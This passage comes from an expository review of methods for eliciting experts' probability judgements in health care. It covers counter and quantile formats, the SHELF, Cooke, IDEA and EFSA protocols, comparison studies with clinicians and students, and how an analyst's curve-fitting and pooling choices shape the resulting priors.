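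After more than a year of intermittent attempts, the team designed its own format. Each question described a patient in words and asked how likely it was that the patient's tumour had, for example, reached a certain layer of the wall. The team asked about likelihood instead of frequency so that nobody would have to picture a large group of patients of a rare type. A vertical scale beside each question had both numbers and words, from "impossible" at 0 through "improbable" near 15% and "fifty-fifty" at 50% to "probable" near 85% and "certain" at 100%. The team grouped related questions, and the specialists answered the easiest ones first, then divided the remaining probability among the others.

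Using this direct-question format, the specialists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. They finished the part about the tumour in about two months of fortnightly interviews, although the interviewers spent about ten hours preparing for each interview. The specialists liked having both words and numbers, and relied more on the words when they were unsure. Words alone would have misled the team, because the specialists used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less.

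Individual cases still influenced the answers. The interviewers noticed that the descriptions often reminded the specialists of particular patients. The specialists also began to compare groups, saying for example that patients with ulcerating tumours were "10% worse off" than similar patients with polyp-shaped ones. The team took this to mean that a tenth of the imagined patients at each depth except the deepest would have had a tumour one level deeper. If the probabilities of the four depths were 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 for polyp-shaped tumours, they would be 0.18, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.13 for ulcerating ones. The team could therefore derive four probabilities from a single remark, and these were certain to add up to 1.

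The team tested the model by using it to predict how far the cancer had advanced in 155 past patients. The stage it rated most likely, out of six, matched the hospital's records for 94 of them, or 61%. That is encouraging, since the specialists had given rough answers, mostly rounded to the nearest 5%. But nobody built a second model from imagined groups or lotteries, and the specialists had already had some practice when they used the new scale, so the test can't show that the scale produced better probabilities. The main evidence for the new format is that two busy specialists could finish the job with it.

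### Counters and quantiles in four protocols

Most projects need fewer numbers and can follow a protocol, a set procedure for questioning experts and combining their answers. The best known include the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), Roger Cooke's classical method, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") and a procedure from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA's guidance describes this procedure and also covers SHELF and Cooke's method.

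| Protocol | What each expert provides | How the answers become one distribution |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Limits, median and quartiles, or counters in ranges | The group discusses them and agrees on one |
| Cooke's method | Quantiles, including for questions with known answers | A weighted average that favours experts who did well on the known answers |
| IDEA | Lowest value, highest value, best estimate, and confidence in that range | Experts discuss, answer again in private, and the analyst averages |
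| EFSA's Delphi procedure | A distribution, revised over several rounds after anonymous feedback | An average with equal weights |

In SHELF, the drug company's doctor would first give the lowest and highest response rates she considered plausible, then her median and quartiles. The counters she laid out earlier correspond to limits of 0 and 60%, a median of 28%, and quartiles of 20% and 38%. She could also use counters in SHELF, and MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, a web program based on SHELF, offers them alongside four kinds of direct question. The experts then compare their distributions and discuss why they differ. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*).

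Cooke's method includes questions that the interviewer can answer and the experts can't. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her informativeness score, which is higher when her ranges are narrow. If her calibration is too poor, her weight is zero. If one expert scores 0.4 for calibration and 1.5 for informativeness, and another scores 0.1 and 2, the products are 0.6 and 0.2, so the first expert gets three quarters of the weight. A short test may not measure calibration well, though. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

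Under IDEA, experts choose a range and then judge how likely it is to contain the truth, instead of finding a range to match a given confidence level. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which epidemiologists and ecologists gave wider ranges when they had to make this judgement and could then revise the range.

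None of the four protocols depends on a hypothetical sample, but imagined cases can help experts check answers given in another form. Williams and colleagues questioned three specialists for a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. The specialists gave medians and quartiles for several conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the new test would detect a case that the standard test missed at first. A program then used the medians to display 100 patients, coloured by test result. A specialist who found the picture implausible could revise the estimates. The counts of patients with the blood marker gave the drug company's doctor a similar check.

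The three specialists also answered ten questions with known answers. SHELF's agreed distributions scored best under two scoring rules, and Cooke's weighted average scored best under a third rule. The specialists stated quantiles throughout, so these scores compare ways of combining their judgements. They don't show whether counters or the picture of 100 patients made anyone more accurate.

### Advice on wording, and what interviewers do

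Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines, including those for the four protocols, and drew up a standard for eliciting expert judgement to inform decisions about which treatments a health service should pay for. They cite a review that found such judgement in 23 of 25 company submissions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England.

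Bojke and colleagues recommend that "simple observable quantities should be elicited where possible", such as probabilities expressed as proportions or frequencies, and that interviewers avoid asking directly for ratios or regression coefficients. They believe that questions should match the way experts express their knowledge, but acknowledge "the lack of empirical evidence to support this assertion". They also found little evidence for most other choices in elicitation.

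Their advice is mainly about what a question should ask about. "What proportion of patients will respond?" and "How many of 100 patients will respond?" both follow it, so it gives an interviewer no reason to prefer counts. They also warn that experts may confuse variation among patients with uncertainty about a rate, and a question about 100 patients could easily encourage that mistake.

To elicit a whole distribution, they accept either fixed ranges, usually with counters, or quantiles. They suggest fixed ranges may be better for experts who are new to elicitation or can't be trained face to face.

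Practice varies as much as the guidelines do. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a 2018 review, cites ten papers that used fixed ranges, six of them with counters, and seven that asked for quantiles. The reasons given for the choice were pilot exercises, earlier use, or the belief that a method was easier for experts. A 2025 review, *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, found that all six published studies it examined asked for limits or quantiles and a central value. Only one of four NICE appraisals in the same review used counters.

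The counter method needs little equipment. For *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons’ Beliefs*, researchers gave each vet 20 five-pence coins and some adhesive putty. The vets stuck the coins onto a laminated sheet to show how much they thought the cure rates of two treatments for footrot in sheep would differ. The researchers chose the method because an earlier study had found it feasible, valid and reliable in a clinical setting.

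### Comparisons with clinicians and students

In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) tested two formats on cancer specialists and urologists. Some prostate cancer drugs can cause a surge of testosterone, which may lead to pressure on the spinal cord. The clinicians judged what proportion of patients with this complication would become paralysed in the legs, using both formats in random order. For the histogram, they placed 20 crosses across ranges of possible proportions. For the hybrid method, they named the lowest, highest and most likely proportions, a computer divided the span into four ranges, and they gave a probability for each range.

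The researchers invited 27 clinicians and managed to interview seven. One abandoned the histogram, protesting, "It can't be done with 20 crosses!" The other six gave these results:

| | Histogram | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating for ease, out of 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Median rating for how well it captured their belief, out of 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Mean of the combined distribution, equal weights | 10% | 14% |
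| Mean of the combined distribution, weighted by a test question | 9% | 19% |

These figures measure ease, the clinicians' own impressions, and agreement between the formats, but not accuracy, because nobody knew the true proportion. Four of the six clinicians preferred the hybrid for future use, and one said it had made them think more. With only six clinicians, the differences in ratings mean little.

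The format also changed how much weight each clinician's opinion received. The researchers weighted the clinicians by their answers to a single question for which published data existed, a weak basis for choosing among experts. With the histogram, two clinicians received more than 90% of the weight, although their answers to the main question were nearly opposite. With the hybrid, the weights were more even.

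None of this affected the decision, because the treatment's estimated cost was between £162,600 and £175,500 per year of healthy life gained, far above the £20,000 to £30,000 that the health service would normally pay. Grigore and colleagues report that the clinicians' answers cut the estimated value of removing all remaining uncertainty by 74% to 86%. But the original model had treated every proportion from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so confident answers could have reduced that value even if they were wrong.

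Physicians have also used counters to express their priors for a real trial, though the study did not compare question formats. *Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms* concerns a 70-patient trial of two treatments for a childhood kidney disease. Before the trial began, 17 physicians each used counters to build a histogram for each treatment. The statisticians fitted a curve to each histogram, combined the physicians' priors under three weighting schemes, and examined how much the trial's conclusions would depend on the prior. The study shows that physicians can do the task and that statisticians can use the results, but it does not show that the physicians' judgements were accurate.

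Bojke and colleagues tested accuracy with 72 students with a background in health, most of them undergraduates. The students played a game in which they treated simulated patients with one of two pills and saw how many recovered each day. They then stated their beliefs about the proportion of all patients who would recover with the better pill. Every student used both counters and quartiles, after seeing either 25 days of fairly steady results or 10 days of erratic ones. The researchers could calculate what the students should have believed, given the results they saw.

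On average, neither format made the students' estimates too high or too low, but the students misjudged how much they had learned. Their distributions were typically almost four times the proper width after 25 steady days, and only about half the proper width after 10 erratic days. They seem to have adjusted too little for the strength of the evidence, much as people ignored the size of a survey in Kim and colleagues' study. After the steady results, quartiles were more likely than counters to produce distributions that were too wide, but the researchers considered the two formats equally suitable overall.

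The students' preferences differed more than their accuracy:

| | Counters | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Found the format easy | 43% | 24% |
| Would choose it in future | 65% | 32% |
| Revised their answer after seeing a group's | 57% (20 of 35) | 32% (12 of 37) |

The last row comes from a later experiment, in which the students saw invented answers from a group. If the difference is real, the format could affect how much experts influence one another in a protocol with several rounds. The groups were too small to settle this, and being willing to revise helps only if the other experts are closer to the truth.

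In 2008, Abbas and colleagues compared two direct formats, one asking for probabilities for fixed values and the other for values for fixed probabilities. According to Bojke and colleagues, students judged the local temperature and the Dow Jones share index, and were less overconfident with fixed values. A later study found relatively little improvement from fixed values. Counters also use fixed values, so the 2008 study gives them some indirect support, but its participants were not experts and did not place counters.

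### Kynn's criticism of elicitation guidance

The shortage of evidence about experts matters because much of the guidance draws on general research into judgement. Kynn (2008), in *The ‘heuristics and biases’ bias in expert elicitation*, argued that statisticians treated Tversky and Kahneman's papers from the early 1970s as definitive, although psychologists had debated the work at the time and later research had "largely refuted many of the claims". She also complained that the statistical literature on elicitation had almost completely ignored more than a decade of research on frequencies, question framing and models of how people think.

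Kahneman and Tversky gave the most direct published answer to Kynn before her article appeared. In their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, they argued that frequency judgements are also "susceptible to large and systematic biases". The experiments on plans and personality profiles support them, since people remained too optimistic or too confident when they judged groups. Kynn's word "refuted" is therefore too strong. But she had good reason to want the frequency research included, because counts reduce some errors, especially when people compare a group with a part of it.

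Not everyone who interviews experts had ignored that research. Nine years before Kynn's article, van der Gaag and colleagues cited Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's work on natural frequencies, tried asking specialists to imagine groups of 100 patients, and dropped the method. A defender of frequency formats could call this test unfair, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's imaginary physician remembered patients she had seen, while the Dutch specialists had to invent most of theirs. The result still matters for practice, because experts are often needed where cases are rare.

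Later guidance continues to emphasise biases. O'Hagan recommends that interviewers follow a recognised protocol designed to minimise them. The list of biases that Falconer and colleagues gave in 2022 begins with three that Tversky and Kahneman made famous: judging by resemblance, judging by how easily examples come to mind, and staying too close to a starting number. Interviewers can guard against such biases and still ask for counts. For example, they can ask for limits first, to reduce the influence of a starting number, and phrase the question as "how many out of 100". The protocols and the frequency research mostly address different problems, and few researchers have tested them together on experts.

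### How analysts' choices change the result

Two analysts can turn identical answers from an expert into different priors. *Practical Challenges and Methodological Flexibility in Prior Elicitation* (Stefan, Evans and Wagenmakers, 2019) illustrates this with the choice of curve. An expert who states a median and two quartiles has fixed only three points, and many curves pass through or very close to them.

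Suppose the drug company's doctor gives quartiles of 20% and 38% and a median of 28%. A normal curve, a beta curve and a log-normal curve, which has a longer right tail, can all match these figures to within about one percentage point. But the probability of a response rate above 60% is about 1% under the normal curve, 1.4% under the beta and 5% under the log-normal. If the company's profit depends on a very high response rate, the analyst's choice of curve could matter more than the doctor's answers. Counters would narrow this choice, since she put none above 60%, but the analyst would still have to decide whether she meant that such a rate was impossible.

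Stefan and colleagues give a second example, which concerns combining several experts. In linear pooling, the analyst averages their probabilities. In logarithmic pooling with equal weights, he multiplies the experts' probabilities for each range, takes the square root if there are two experts, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that a second doctor is more optimistic about the drug:

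| Response rate | Below 20% | 20–40% | Above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Second doctor | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Linear pooling | 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

With logarithmic pooling, the second doctor's zero makes the pooled probability zero despite the first doctor's 0.25, even if the second doctor only ran short of counters. Linear pooling avoids this, but it can produce a distribution with two peaks when experts disagree. In the motor neurone disease study, Williams and colleagues doubted that such a distribution made sense, because it favoured detection rates near 80% and near 100% but gave little probability to 90%.

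The analyst also chooses the experts, the ranges, the order of the questions and the weights. Stefan and colleagues worry that undocumented choices allow abuse, since a researcher could try several procedures and keep the prior that suits him. They call for analysts to disclose their choices and suggest checking how much the conclusions change under other reasonable ones. The drug company could fix the curve and the pooling rule before the interviews, then repeat its calculation with alternatives. If a different curve would reverse its decision to develop the drug, the analyst should go back and ask the doctor about response rates above 60%.
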